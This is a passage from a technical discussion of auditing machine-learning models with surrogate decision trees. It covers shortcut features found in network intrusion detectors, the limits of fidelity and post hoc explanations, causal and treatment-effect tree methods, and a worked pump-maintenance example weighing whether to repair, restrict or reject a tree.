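Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity by the F1 score, treating the model's outputs as the right answers. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines precision, the share of cases flagged by the tree that the model also flags, with recall, the share of cases flagged by the model that the tree also flags. For models with numerical outputs, they use R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the tree reproduces.

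Step 7 deals with the instability of trees. When Jacobs and colleagues left it out and extracted 50 trees from one model, most agreed well with each other, but a few had a mean agreement of only about 80%. Adding the misclassified cases in step 4 made the largest trees about 20% smaller and slightly more faithful, but made no difference to the small ones.

The pruning in step 6 needs care in a safety audit because a branch with few cases could describe a rare and dangerous state of a pump. Jacobs and colleagues argue that such branches often reflect overfitting and that people can ignore them when explaining a model's main decisions. Pruning also lowers fidelity. One of their trees went from 0.99 to 0.94 when they cut it to three branches, so the audit record should give the fidelity of the tree that the experts read.

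### Shortcuts in intrusion detection

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models that classify network traffic, after first reproducing the models' excellent test scores. They were looking mainly for shortcuts, which are proxies that a model can exploit because of how the data was produced. The scores in this table are F1 scores, except for Kitsune.

| Model | Feature exposed by the tree | Fidelity | Before the disturbance | After the disturbance |
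|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for VPN traffic | Three bytes near the start of the recording | 1.00 | 0.955 | 0.955 with those three bytes changed, 0.398 with the first 128 changed |
| Random forest for Heartbleed attacks | Largest packet in the server's replies | 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.000 on 1,000 new attacks |
| nPrintML, for several kinds of attack | Bits of the time-to-live value | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.282 on traffic from a campus |
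| Kitsune, an anomaly detector | Number of packets in a time window | 0.99 | Anomaly scores up to 14 | Scores within the range of harmless traffic |

The first model distinguishes VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the others had, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes. Byte 49, for example, was a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the rest. A tree with three splits on such bytes reproduced all of the model's classifications.

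The network's score did not change when the three bytes in the VPN recordings were altered to imitate other traffic, although according to that tree the network should have misclassified all of the recordings. The surrogate had perfect fidelity but had picked out the wrong bytes, or at least not all the bytes that mattered, because many header bytes carried the same information and could not be told apart using the test cases. The score fell only when Jacobs and colleagues altered whole ranges, to 0.856 for bytes 32 to 63, 0.734 for bytes 0 to 63 and 0.398 for bytes 0 to 127. The last range probably extends beyond the headers, so some of the drop to 0.398 may come from the loss of legitimate information.

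Heartbleed is an attack that makes a server send back pieces of its memory. In the training data the attackers never closed their connections, which produced unusually large reply packets and unusually long total times between replies. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the first leak, and the forest missed all of them. The new packets were similar in size to the old ones, so the tree's rule about large packets should still have caught the attacks. The forest must have depended on the timing as well, or on something else that the rule left out.

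For nPrintML, the tree pointed to the time-to-live value (TTL), a counter that the sender sets on each packet and each router along the way lowers by one. The dataset's creators launched the attacks from outside the network and produced the harmless traffic inside it, so the two kinds of traffic had different TTLs. Jacobs and colleagues removed the TTL and other prominent features in turn, retraining the model each time. It still scored 0.990 with only one optional header field left, so removing only the TTL shortcut would have achieved almost nothing.

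The fall to 0.282 on campus traffic can't be attributed to the TTL alone, because the test changed many conditions at once and took its labels from another detector's alerts. The test did confirm one branch of the tree, which recognised port scans (searches for open entry points) by the absence of a second packet. Most campus scans had a second packet, and the model found only 14% of them.

The Kitsune test was the most direct. The tree indicated that the model reacts to packet volume. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the attack packets without changing their order, the anomaly scores fell, as the tree predicted.

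Jacobs and colleagues stress that a single confirmed shortcut is enough to conclude that a model cannot be trusted, but failing to find one does not show that it can. They also treat a suspicious tree as a reason for further tests, because a tree with very few features might mean only that the task is easy. For example, an auditor of the VPN network who changed the three bytes, saw no effect and stopped there would have approved a model that relied on other parts of the same headers.

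Any model trained on the same data may be able to use such shortcuts. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, trained random forests on only the destination port, the number that directs a packet to a particular service. Across ten intrusion-detection data sets, the forests separated attacks from harmless traffic with 70% to 100% accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of both. An auditor can run this kind of check on any suspect column. A high score shows that the data contain the shortcut, but the auditor still has to query the model to find out whether it uses that shortcut.

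### Collecting new data after each shortcut

If the shortcut lies in the data, a surrogate tree can show which new data to collect. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *In Search of netUnicorn*, on their own task of detecting attempts to break into a web server by guessing passwords. netUnicorn is a platform that generates and records network traffic on request. The researchers trained four kinds of model on traffic from a university campus and tested them on traffic between commercial cloud services.

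In the first round, all four models scored 1.0 on campus traffic and no more than 0.66 in the cloud. The trees that Trustee extracted all tested at the root whether the TTL was at most 63. Nearly all the campus computers that produced harmless traffic had the same TTL, because the campus network is flat and distances within it vary little. The models therefore treated other values as signs of an attack, and most of their errors in the cloud were false alarms.

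Beltiukov and colleagues collected new data from a more varied mix of computers. The TTL disappeared from the root, but the initial window size replaced it as a shortcut. This is the amount of data that the server announces it can accept when it first replies. It may be weakly related to an attack, because an overloaded server accepts less, but the models relied on it far more than that relation could justify.

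For the next round, Beltiukov and colleagues made the attack tool open a separate connection for each password and increased the amount and variety of harmless traffic. The new trees split on the average size of data segments and the variation in packet length, which one would expect to differ between ordinary use and repeated password guessing. The researchers saw no obvious shortcut in these trees.

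| Model | Initial data: campus / cloud | After the first new collection | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (a neural network) | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Random forest | 1.00 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.69 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 1.00 / 0.66 | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

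The campus scores fell while the cloud scores rose, as should happen when a model loses an accidental clue and has to use more general ones. An auditor who saw only the campus scores would have concluded that each new data set made the models worse.

More data alone did not have the same effect. When Beltiukov and colleagues doubled the data without acting on the explanations, the cloud scores were 0.51 to 0.57 in the initial round and 0.67 to 0.82 in the next. The scores after the second targeted collection were 0.92 to 0.95.

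Beltiukov and colleagues also applied LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain one prediction at a time. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs near a single case, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features. Both methods ranked the TTL as the most important feature in all 100 randomly chosen cases from the initial round. They also pointed to the window size after the first new collection and to no obvious shortcut after the second, so all three methods would have revealed the same problems. The researchers nevertheless prefer tools that describe the whole model, such as Trustee, which they consider better at finding the root causes of a bias. With LIME and SHAP, an auditor has to examine many predictions and do further work before concluding that the model as a whole relies on a shortcut. Several of the researchers had also developed Trustee, so an independent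 comparison would be stronger evidence.

They say they can't guarantee the final models are free of other biases, and a further test supports this caution. When the attacker used a different password-guessing tool, F1 scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, mainly because the models missed more attacks. Retraining with traffic from both tools raised the scores to between 0.91 and 0.96.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

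These successes seem to conflict with *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). A post hoc explanation comes from a separate analysis of a finished model. Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in images, such as a hospital's name tag on X-rays of children below a certain stage of development, and trained networks that demonstrably relied on them. They then checked whether explanations revealed this reliance.

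When the researchers knew about a visible shortcut and examined images that contained it, the explanations usually revealed it. Background blur was much harder to detect, even when the researchers knew about it. When they examined only images without the shortcut, explanations of the defective networks did not reliably reveal the defect. Some methods also highlighted the name tag for networks that did not use it.

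Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a model for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a defective model was 4. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, which is still not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw how strongly the model responded to named concepts rejected it, with a median of 2.

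The study tests three kinds of explanation for image networks: maps of important pixels, scores for concepts that the user chooses in advance, and lists of influential training examples. It does not test surrogate trees. Trees might do better on tabular data because, unlike a blurred background in an image, each feature has a named column, so an unexpected one can appear at the root even if no one asked about it.

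In *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, Bastani, Bastani and Kim extracted a tree from a random forest trained on medical records to predict diabetes risk. Their program generates artificial patients for each node and labels them with the forest, so that even small branches have enough cases. The tree's fidelity, measured as an AUC against the forest's classifications, was 0.94, while two simpler surrogates reached at most 0.87.

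Three physicians examined the tree and noticed that it classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain or certain other complaints. This was strange because none of these conditions protects against diabetes. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in the patient data, so the extraction had not introduced it. The physicians suspected that patients with more diagnoses see doctors more often and therefore receive more preventive care. In records from other providers, patients with no visit in the previous year did have diabetes more often than those with one visit.

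The asthma rule had the same problem. A clinic that used the forest to decide who needs preventive care might withdraw it from people whose risk was low because they had been receiving it. Nobody had told the physicians to look for this problem, and none of the features in this part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential, so a ranking of features by influence would probably not have revealed it.

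Bastani and colleagues also suggest that if experts approve a faithful tree, the forest it approximates is probably free of serious bias. This inference is weaker than the discovery, because the tree can omit a proxy that matters in only a few cases, and experts can approve a proxy that has a plausible name.

An extracted tree can also miss a shortcut that is absent from the audit data, as Adebayo and colleagues found for other explanation methods when the images lacked the shortcut. Suppose a network flags a pump if it has a ticket or is overheating, and the auditor extracts a tree using only records from the start of a shift, when no new fault has a ticket. The tree will split on overheating alone and agree with the network on every one of those records. The auditor therefore has to include cases in which the suspect features vary, and can choose those features using the labels that the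 experts assigned before the audit.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Later work has mostly confirmed the limits of fidelity. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained linear surrogates for neural networks. On medical insurance cost data, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but predicted the real costs less well (R² of 0.67) than a linear model trained directly on the data (0.78). The network itself reached 0.87, so the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed accounted for much of the network's accuracy.

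In a test on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained on middle-income areas and then moved to the highest-income ones. Fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the surrogate went from predicting prices worse than the network to predicting them better. Measuring fidelity alone would therefore not have revealed that the network had become less reliable. The experiments were few and used linear surrogates, but for trees too, agreement with a model is different from accuracy about the world.

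More shortcuts have also been reported in network security. In the January 2025 editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues examined nine models from eight reproducible papers and judged none of the models credible. They traced every failure to the training data. Seven of the nine cases had already appeared in the 2022 paper on Trustee, so only two are new. Both are recent models that use transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. The editorial has not been peer reviewed, its sample was informal, and its writers include the developers of Trustee.

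*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) finds that shortcut features still account for much of the performance of traffic classifiers, and argues that performance scores alone cannot reveal this. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) presents BiasSeeker, a partly automated method that, unlike Trustee, searches the data for shortcuts without relying on a particular model. This avoids the mismatch between tree and model, but it cannot show which of the available shortcuts a given model has learned.

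Researchers still use surrogate trees in the older way. *UNAD+* (2026) uses them to explain a random forest that detects attacks, and reports high fidelity. D'hooge and colleagues could classify both of its data sets, CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD, well by destination port or the equivalent service field. On such data, a surrogate tree can have high fidelity even if the forest it describes relies on a shortcut.

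*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted surrogates around individual cases and found that the fidelity of ordinary trees dropped sharply as the networks being explained grew more complex. Trees with soft splits, which send a case partly down both branches, stayed much more faithful, but a path through them is no longer a plain if-then rule. For surrogates that cover a whole model, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where they are unreliable. In the pump example, this would show that the overheating tree, with its 87% fidelity, agrees with the model on every pump in three groups and on none of the cool pumps with a ticket.

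An auditor can eliminate the gap between a random forest and the tree that stands in for it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes "born-again trees", a 2020 method that turns a forest into the smallest single tree with the same output for every possible input. The problem is NP-hard, so the method may take too long for a large forest, and even the smallest equivalent tree may be too big to read. When the method does work, every suspicious split reflects the forest's behaviour, so the auditor can go straight to asking whether that behaviour matches the intended causes.

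## Repairing the tree or restricting its use

Once an auditor has traced a bad rule to its source, the designers can change the tree, the data or the decisions the component makes. Some remedies require knowing only when a value enters the records, while others require assumptions about the whole causal graph. It makes sense to try the least demanding ones first.

| Remedy | What the designers must know | How it can fail |
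|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature | When its value comes into existence | Another column carries the same information |
| Impose the direction of an effect | Whether the feature raises or lowers the risk | The tree still relies on a proxy |
| Collect new data | What produces the unwanted correlation | The new data contain a different shortcut |
| Change the split criterion | Which features come before the outcome, and whether the table includes all common causes | An effect of the outcome passes the causal test |
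| Restrict the use | Where the rules hold, and how to recognise those cases in operation | Nobody notices that a case lies outside the limits |

### Removing features that arrive too late

If a value doesn't exist when the component has to decide, the designers can delete its column without settling any dispute about causes. Deleting the ticket from the pump table leaves overheating as the only feature, and the new tree has the two rules the designers wanted. They should retrain the tree instead of cutting the split out of the old one, because the learner chose every later split to suit the groups that the ticket had formed.

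If the table has more columns, deleting one proxy may move another to the root. Suppose the table also shows whether somebody has ordered a spare part, which is true of 85 of the 100 faulty pumps and 15 of the 100 sound ones. Splitting on this column gains 0.390 bits, less than the 0.531 for the ticket but more than the 0.278 for overheating. Once the ticket column is deleted, the spare-part column becomes the root, and it is just as useless at the start of a shift. The same thing happened with nPrintML when Jacobs and colleagues removed its most prominent features. The designers should therefore delete all at once the features that the experts labelled as effects of the outcome, then check the new root.

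A model that predicts the deleted column from the remaining ones can help find substitutes, but it can't identify them by itself. Overheating matches the ticket on 148 of the 200 pumps, because heat causes faults and faults lead to tickets. An auditor who removed every column that predicts the ticket would also remove overheating, which is a cause of the faults.

Deleting a legitimate feature can also lead the tree to use a proxy for it. If the hospital in the dating app example deleted age to protect its patients' privacy, the tree would use the app feature instead.

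### Imposing the direction of an effect

Engineers often know that a cause raises the risk without knowing by how much. They can give the learner this knowledge as a monotonicity constraint, such as "recorded overheating never lowers the predicted risk". One common method works during training:

1. When the learner considers a split on the constrained feature, it rejects the split if the predicted risk moves in the wrong direction.
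2. If it accepts the split, it takes the midpoint between the risks of the two branches.
3. It rejects any later split that would give a leaf on the low-risk side a risk above the midpoint, or a leaf on the high-risk side a risk below it.

Enforcing the constraint during training can be stricter than the requirement. If the pump tree splits on overheating first, the branches have fault rates of 80% and 20%, with a midpoint of 50%. Splitting the cool pumps on the ticket would produce a leaf with a rate of 69%, which is above the midpoint, so the learner rejects that split even though the full four-leaf tree satisfies the requirement. An alternative is to train several trees without the constraint and keep only those that pass the check on all leaves.

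The constraint does not stop a tree from relying on a proxy, as the pruned pump tree shows. It can also reduce accuracy, as it did in Kumar's earthquake model.

A constraint also cannot supply an effect that is missing from the data. Suppose the designers of the pneumonia system had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk of death. Since asthma patients died less often in the records, the learner would reject a split on asthma and treat those patients like similar patients without asthma. This removes the dangerous rule, but the predicted risk may still be too low for an asthma patient at home. The tree could also reproduce the pattern by splitting on another column, such as use of an asthma medicine.

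Some effects have no single direction. Both very low and very high heart rates are dangerous. If the tree were constrained so that risk must rise with heart rate, it could not give a patient with a rate of 30 a higher risk than a similar patient with a rate of 70.

### Collecting data in which the proxy fails

If the designers know what produces a correlation, they can collect records in which the correlation is absent. For the pumps, they would record the features at the start of a shift, before anybody opens tickets for new faults, and then inspect every pump to get the true labels.

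Suppose the plant adds 200 such records, with the same rates of overheating and faults as before and no open tickets. Over all 400 records, the ticket's gain falls to 0.172 bits, while the gain for overheating stays at 0.278 bits, so overheating moves to the root. The pruned tree has three leaves and flags a pump if it is overheating or has a ticket. It is right for 85% of the pumps in the old records and 80% in the new ones. It can still flag a pump only because it has an open ticket, but it no longer misses overheating pumps that have no ticket.

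Changing the predictions takes far fewer new records than changing the root. With 34 new records in the same proportions, most hot pumps without a ticket are faulty, so their leaf changes its label. Moving overheating to the root takes about 85, so an auditor who checked only the root after the first 34 would miss the change in predictions.

New data can contain new shortcuts, as Beltiukov and colleagues found when the window size replaced the time-to-live value as the shortcut. At the pump plant, a special inspection team might record temperatures to more decimal places for pumps that sound damaged, and the number of decimals would then predict the fault. Collecting the data also takes time and money, because someone has to inspect the pumps that look undamaged. In medicine, collecting it may be unethical.

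### Causal decision trees

Changing the split criterion seems more direct. The learner could choose splits by testing whether a feature is still associated with the label among records that are otherwise alike, rather than by how well the feature predicts the label. The causal decision trees of Li and colleagues do this with the Mantel-Haenszel test, which checks for an association between two yes/no variables across several groups of records.

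The groups, called strata, contain records with the same values of the other relevant features. In stratum k, let a and b be the numbers of records with outcomes 1 and 0 among those where the tested feature is 1. Let c and d be the same numbers where the feature is 0, and let n be the total. Then

MH = ( |Σₖ (ad − bc)/n| − ½ )² / Σₖ [ (a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d) / (n²(n−1)) ]

Each term in the upper sum is the number of records with both the feature and the outcome, minus the number expected if the two were unrelated. The lower sum is the variance of that difference. An MH above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The learner uses the test as follows:

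1. Find the features that are correlated with the outcome at the current node, and keep at most the ten strongest.
2. Test each of them in strata formed by the others.
3. Split on the feature with the highest MH, or stop if no value is significant.
4. Repeat in each branch, up to a maximum depth.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves that predict the same label.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with 100 records and three features, A, B and C. The strata for testing A are below.

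| Stratum | A = 1: outcome 1 / 0 | A = 0: outcome 1 / 0 | Difference from expected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0, C = 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B = 0, C = 1 | 0 / 5 | 20 / 0 | −4.00 | 0.67 |
| B = 1, C = 0 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | +5.00 | 1.32 |
| B = 1, C = 1 | 15 / 0 | 0 / 20 | +8.57 | 2.16 |

The differences add up to 9.57 and the variances to 4.14, so MH = (9.57 − 0.5)² / 4.14 = 19.9. The paper prints 17.5, which does not follow from its table and formula. Its tree has A at the root and tests B among the records with A = 0. MH for that test is 54.2, not the printed 49. All these values are far above 3.84, so the errors don't affect which associations are significant.

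The order of the splits is a more serious problem. B's MH at the root is 25.0, higher than A's, so the algorithm's own rule would put B there. A greedy learner would also start with B, which gains 0.161 bits against 0.117 for A. The table also shows that an effect can be significant without being consistent. Where B = 0 and C = 1, all five records with A = 1 have outcome 0, while all twenty with A = 0 have outcome 1. A reader who took "A causes the outcome" from the tree would get the direction of the effect wrong for this group.

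#### How well the method finds causes

For a larger test, Li and colleagues generated 50 data sets of 10,000 records each from random causal graphs. They compared their trees with the PC algorithm, a standard program that infers a causal graph from statistical independences. They measured recall, the share of the true relations that a method finds.

| Variables in each data set | Recall of causal decision trees | Recall of the PC algorithm |
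|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 75% |
| 40 | 77% | 79% |
| 60 | 89% | 78% |
| 80 | 94% | 90% |
| 100 | 85% | 94% |

These figures don't show that the trees separate causes from effects. The "true relations" were all the variables directly connected to the outcome, whether the arrow ran towards it or away from it, so a tree that found the repair ticket would count as a success. The comparison also leaves out precision, the share of a method's findings that are correct, even though a program that labelled every variable a cause would have a recall of 100%.

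In a further experiment, the reported recall was 77% to 89% for relations that hold only in part of the data. But in the graphs used, only one variable was connected to the outcome. The additional relations came from running a variant of the PC algorithm on the two halves of each data set and treating the results as the truth. Since the graphs contain no such relations, these results were probably chance patterns, and the recall measures how often two methods agree about them.

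On real data, where the true causes are unknown, Li and colleagues use common sense to judge their trees. In American census records, C4.5 splits first on education, while their method splits first on being under 30, which they consider the stronger influence on income. They describe the trees as a source of hypotheses for follow-up studies and accept some false positives. Safety auditors would need those follow-up studies before calling a feature a cause.

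#### The test on the pump data

The pumps show what the method does with a proxy that is an effect of the outcome.

| Feature tested | Strata | Difference from expected, by stratum | Total variance | MH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Overheating or not | 12.8 and 12.8 | 6.22 | 101 |
| Overheating | Ticket or not | 5.4 and 5.4 | 3.50 | 30 |

Both features pass easily, and the causal decision tree puts the ticket at the root. It then splits both branches on overheating, but the merging step removes those splits because they don't change any label. This leaves the same tree that greedy learning and pruning produced, except that its documentation would now describe the ticket as a cause.

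The designers can solve this problem by applying time order first. With the ticket excluded, overheating has an MH of 69 and goes to the root. But this requires the same knowledge that would have let them delete the ticket column and keep their ordinary learner.

The test also handles interactions poorly. In the valve example, neither valve is correlated with the label by itself, so step 1 discards both real causes and keeps only the proxy P. With no other features left to form strata, P gets an MH of 7.2 and appears in the tree as a cause. Forming strata from all the features would correctly reject P, but it would still miss the valves, because each valve's effect reverses depending on the other valve and the differences add up to zero.

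Unrecorded common causes are a problem too. Without age in the hospital records, the dating app would pass the test.

### Other split criteria with a causal label

The causal score of Rayegan and Menzies ranks splits exactly as information gain does, so it too prefers the ticket to overheating.

Anything new must therefore come from their filter, which removes a feature as a "confounder" if another feature accounts for its association with the label. But in that pattern, the confounder is the other feature. The filter can also remove a real cause, such as the blocked cooling valve, that acts through another feature.

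Duplicate features cause a further problem. If a pump has two temperature sensors with identical readings, neither reading is associated with faults once the other is taken into account, so the filter as described would remove both.

Rayegan and Menzies plan to compare 20 ordinary trees with 20 trees that use the new score and the filter, on each of more than 120 data sets. The ordinary trees reduce variance instead of entropy, so a difference could come from either the score or the filter. They will measure stability and performance, but neither would show that the remaining features are causes, since the ticket would do well on both.

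A splitting criterion can contain causal information if somebody supplies it. In *The Causal Loss*, Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2021) start from a complete causal model, including the equations that produce each variable. They simulate 100,000 records without interventions and another 100,000 for each variable they intervene on. A network trained on these records estimates probabilities under intervention, and the tree learner chooses the splits whose predicted labels are most probable under the network's estimates.

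On three small benchmark problems, these trees were exactly as accurate as scikit-learn's ordinary trees, at 84.7%, 56.3% and 85.1%. Willig and colleagues show the causal tree for one of the problems, and it is much smaller than the ordinary one. They list the need for a complete model as a drawback. Designers who had such a model for the pumps would already know that tickets don't cause faults.

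Mixing causal and ordinary criteria can recover accuracy. Nogueira, Ferreira and Gama (2021), in *Semi-causal decision trees*, report a mean error of 11.3% for their hybrid on ten data sets, against 10.2% for a version of C4.5 and 23.7% and 25.1% for two causal baselines. Because a tree can score well on ordinary records by splitting on proxies, these results do not show that causal splits are poor choices or that the hybrid avoids proxies.

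### Trees that estimate the effect of a treatment

The term "causal tree" usually refers to a method that Susan Athey and Guido Imbens published in 2016. The analyst names one treatment in advance, and the tree divides the cases into groups for which that treatment has different effects. It does not search for the causes of an outcome.

Suppose engineers fit extra fans to randomly chosen pumps in two halls. In the old hall, 70% of the pumps without an extra fan fail, compared with 65% of the pumps with one. In the new hall, the rates are 40% and 10%. Engineers using an ordinary tree that predicts failures would send inspectors to the old hall, where the risk is higher. Engineers using a causal tree would put the fans in the new hall, where they prevent 30 failures per 100 pumps instead of 5. The causal tree doesn't explain why pumps in the old hall fail so often, and the hall itself need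 not cause anything.

Teng and Lin describe the method as choosing splits that should keep the error of the estimated effects small. It uses one part of the data to place the splits and another to estimate the effect in each leaf. This separation, called honest estimation, keeps an effect from looking large only because the learner searched for large effects.

A special criterion may not even be necessary. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects Without Causal Heuristics*, study the search for the group that benefits most. They assume that the cases fall into distinct groups, within which each treatment option gives the same distribution of outcomes, and that no unrecorded variable influences both the treatment and the outcome. Under these assumptions, they prove that the group with the largest effect is one of the groups that generated the data. Finding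 those groups is then an ordinary prediction problem:

1. Grow and prune a CART tree that predicts the outcome from the features and the treatment.
2. Take the rule for each leaf and delete any condition on the treatment.
3. In held-out data, compare the outcomes of treated and untreated cases that satisfy the shortened rule.
4. Choose the rule with the largest difference.

On 77 partly simulated data sets, where the true effects were known, this procedure found the best group of the seven methods compared in 51.9% of cases. The average true effect in its chosen groups was 10.5, compared with 7.8 for the Athey and Imbens tree. Yang and colleagues suggest that causal criteria perform worse when a node contains many treated cases and few untreated ones, because the estimated effect is noisy. Ordinary purity scores don't use that estimate while the tree is growing.

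The causal conclusion in this result comes from naming the treatment, assuming no hidden common causes, and comparing treated with untreated cases, so the result does not justify a causal reading of ordinary CART splits. If an analyst named the repair ticket as the treatment, the same procedure would estimate that tickets greatly increase faults.

Teng and Lin designed the De-paradox Tree for records in which people chose their own treatment. It first splits the cases into groups where treated and untreated people have similar features. Within each group, it looks for subgroups that would do better with opposite treatments. In simulations with varying effects, it recommended the wrong treatment less often than the rival methods.

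Its results on the job training data are much less certain. The estimated effect on earnings, on a transformed scale, is −0.14 overall but 1.18, 0.88 and 0.23 in the three groups that the tree finds. The 95% intervals of all four estimates include zero, so the data do not establish that the programme benefits any group, or even that the effect changes sign within the groups. Teng and Lin nevertheless conclude that it seems to benefit all three. The method also requires users to exclude colliders, which they can identify only from a causal graph.

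Treatment-effect trees are useful for auditing a classifier that recommends an action. The hospital's decision about whether to treat asthma patients at home is an example. But every such method needs comparable cases with and without the treatment, which the pneumonia records do not provide.

### Restricting where the component may act

If the designers can't repair the tree, they may still be able to use it for some decisions. A restriction works only if the people or software making each decision can determine at the time whether the tree may be used for that case.

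Letting the component act only when the ticket and overheating agree, and leaving the rest to engineers, does not prevent a high error rate at the start of a shift. In the training records, the two agree on 148 pumps and give the wrong label for 4 of them (2.7%). At the start of a shift, no new fault has a ticket, so they agree only on the 100 cool pumps. The component passes all of these as sound, but 20 are faulty, an error rate of 20%.

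The restriction should instead depend on whether a technician has inspected the pump, because that is what makes the ticket informative. If the software has access to inspection records, it can use the ticket rule after an inspection, with 90% accuracy, and the overheating rule before one, with 80% accuracy. The records must be reliable, though. If they wrongly marked one in ten uninspected pumps as inspected, accuracy before inspection would fall from 80% to 77%.

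Restrictions also weaken as people get used to the component. A busy engineer who must confirm every alarm may begin to do so without looking. The requirement also does not help with faults that raise no alarm. The operator should therefore log how often the component acts outside its limits and how often people overrule it.

### When dropping the ticket pays

Suppose the plant wants a single rule for decisions both before and after inspections. The table gives the errors per 200 pumps.

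| Rule | After inspection: missed faults / false alarms | Accuracy | Before inspection: missed faults / false alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 10 / 10 | 90% | 100 / 0 | 50% |
| Overheating | 20 / 20 | 80% | 20 / 20 | 80% |
| Overheating or ticket | 2 / 28 | 85% | 20 / 20 | 80% |

Replacing the ticket rule with the overheating rule lowers accuracy by 10 points where tickets exist and raises it by 30 points where they can't exist yet. Let q be the share of decisions made before an inspection. If all errors are equally bad, the replacement is worthwhile when 30q > 10(1 − q), that is, when q is above one quarter.

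This threshold is imprecise. With 200 records, the 95% interval for the loss of 10 points runs from about 3 to 17 points. Even if the gain of 30 were known exactly, the threshold could be between 9% and 36%. If 20% of a plant's decisions come before an inspection, these records aren't enough to tell whether the plant is above or below the threshold.

Unequal costs also move the threshold. If a missed fault costs c times as much as a false alarm, the change costs 10c + 10 after inspections and saves 80c − 20 before them. It pays when

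q > (c + 1) / (9c − 1)

| Cost of a missed fault, in false alarms | Share of early decisions above which dropping the ticket pays |
|---|---|
| ½ | 43% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 4 | 14% |

If a missed fault is less than a quarter as bad as a false alarm, the change is never worthwhile, because even an alarm that is right 80% of the time does more harm than good. If a missed fault is more than four times as bad (c > 4), neither rule is the best choice at the start of a shift. Inspecting all 200 pumps causes 100 unnecessary inspections and misses nothing, while the overheating rule's errors are as bad as 20c + 20 unnecessary inspections, which is more than 100. Given the consequences that the designers wrote down for each kind of error, c may well be above four at this plant. The engineers could then still use temperature readings to decide which pumps to inspect first, but not which ones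 to skip.

If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, the combined rule is at least as good as the overheating rule in both situations, and it beats the ticket rule when more than one seventh of the decisions come before an inspection. If a missed fault is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm, the combined rule beats the ticket rule in both situations. However, it breaks the requirement that the alarm not use the ticket. The designers could weaken that requirement so that a ticket may add an alarm but never cancel one, and record why they did so. They would have to reconsider if technicians began to open tickets for routine servicing, because every such ticket would then stop a pump.

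### Accept, restrict, repair or reject

A rule can be acceptable without being causal. For example, a program that sorts past maintenance records can use the ticket. The auditor should confirm that the rule's errors are tolerable where people will use it, and should name the change that would end the approval, such as a new policy on tickets.

Restricting the tree's use is suitable when a rule holds only in some cases and the component can reliably identify them, for example from an accurate record of inspections. If the restriction depends on people remembering it, the designers need to show that people do so in practice.

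A repair makes sense when the designers know what is wrong and the data contain what a better tree needs. The COVID-19 tree may be an example, since new thresholds might be enough to fix it. After a repair, the whole audit has to start again, because retraining can change every rule in the tree. The new audit also needs fresh test data. If designers try five repairs that are all truly 80% accurate and test them on the same 200 records, the highest-scoring one will appear up to about three percentage points more accurate than it is.

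The remaining option is to reject the tree for the intended decision, which is right when its rules would be used to choose an action whose results are not in the data. No deletion, constraint or split criterion can give the risk for asthma patients at home when the records cover only patients in hospital. The hospital would first have to obtain outcomes for comparable patients treated at home, and until then its physicians would have to decide without the tree.
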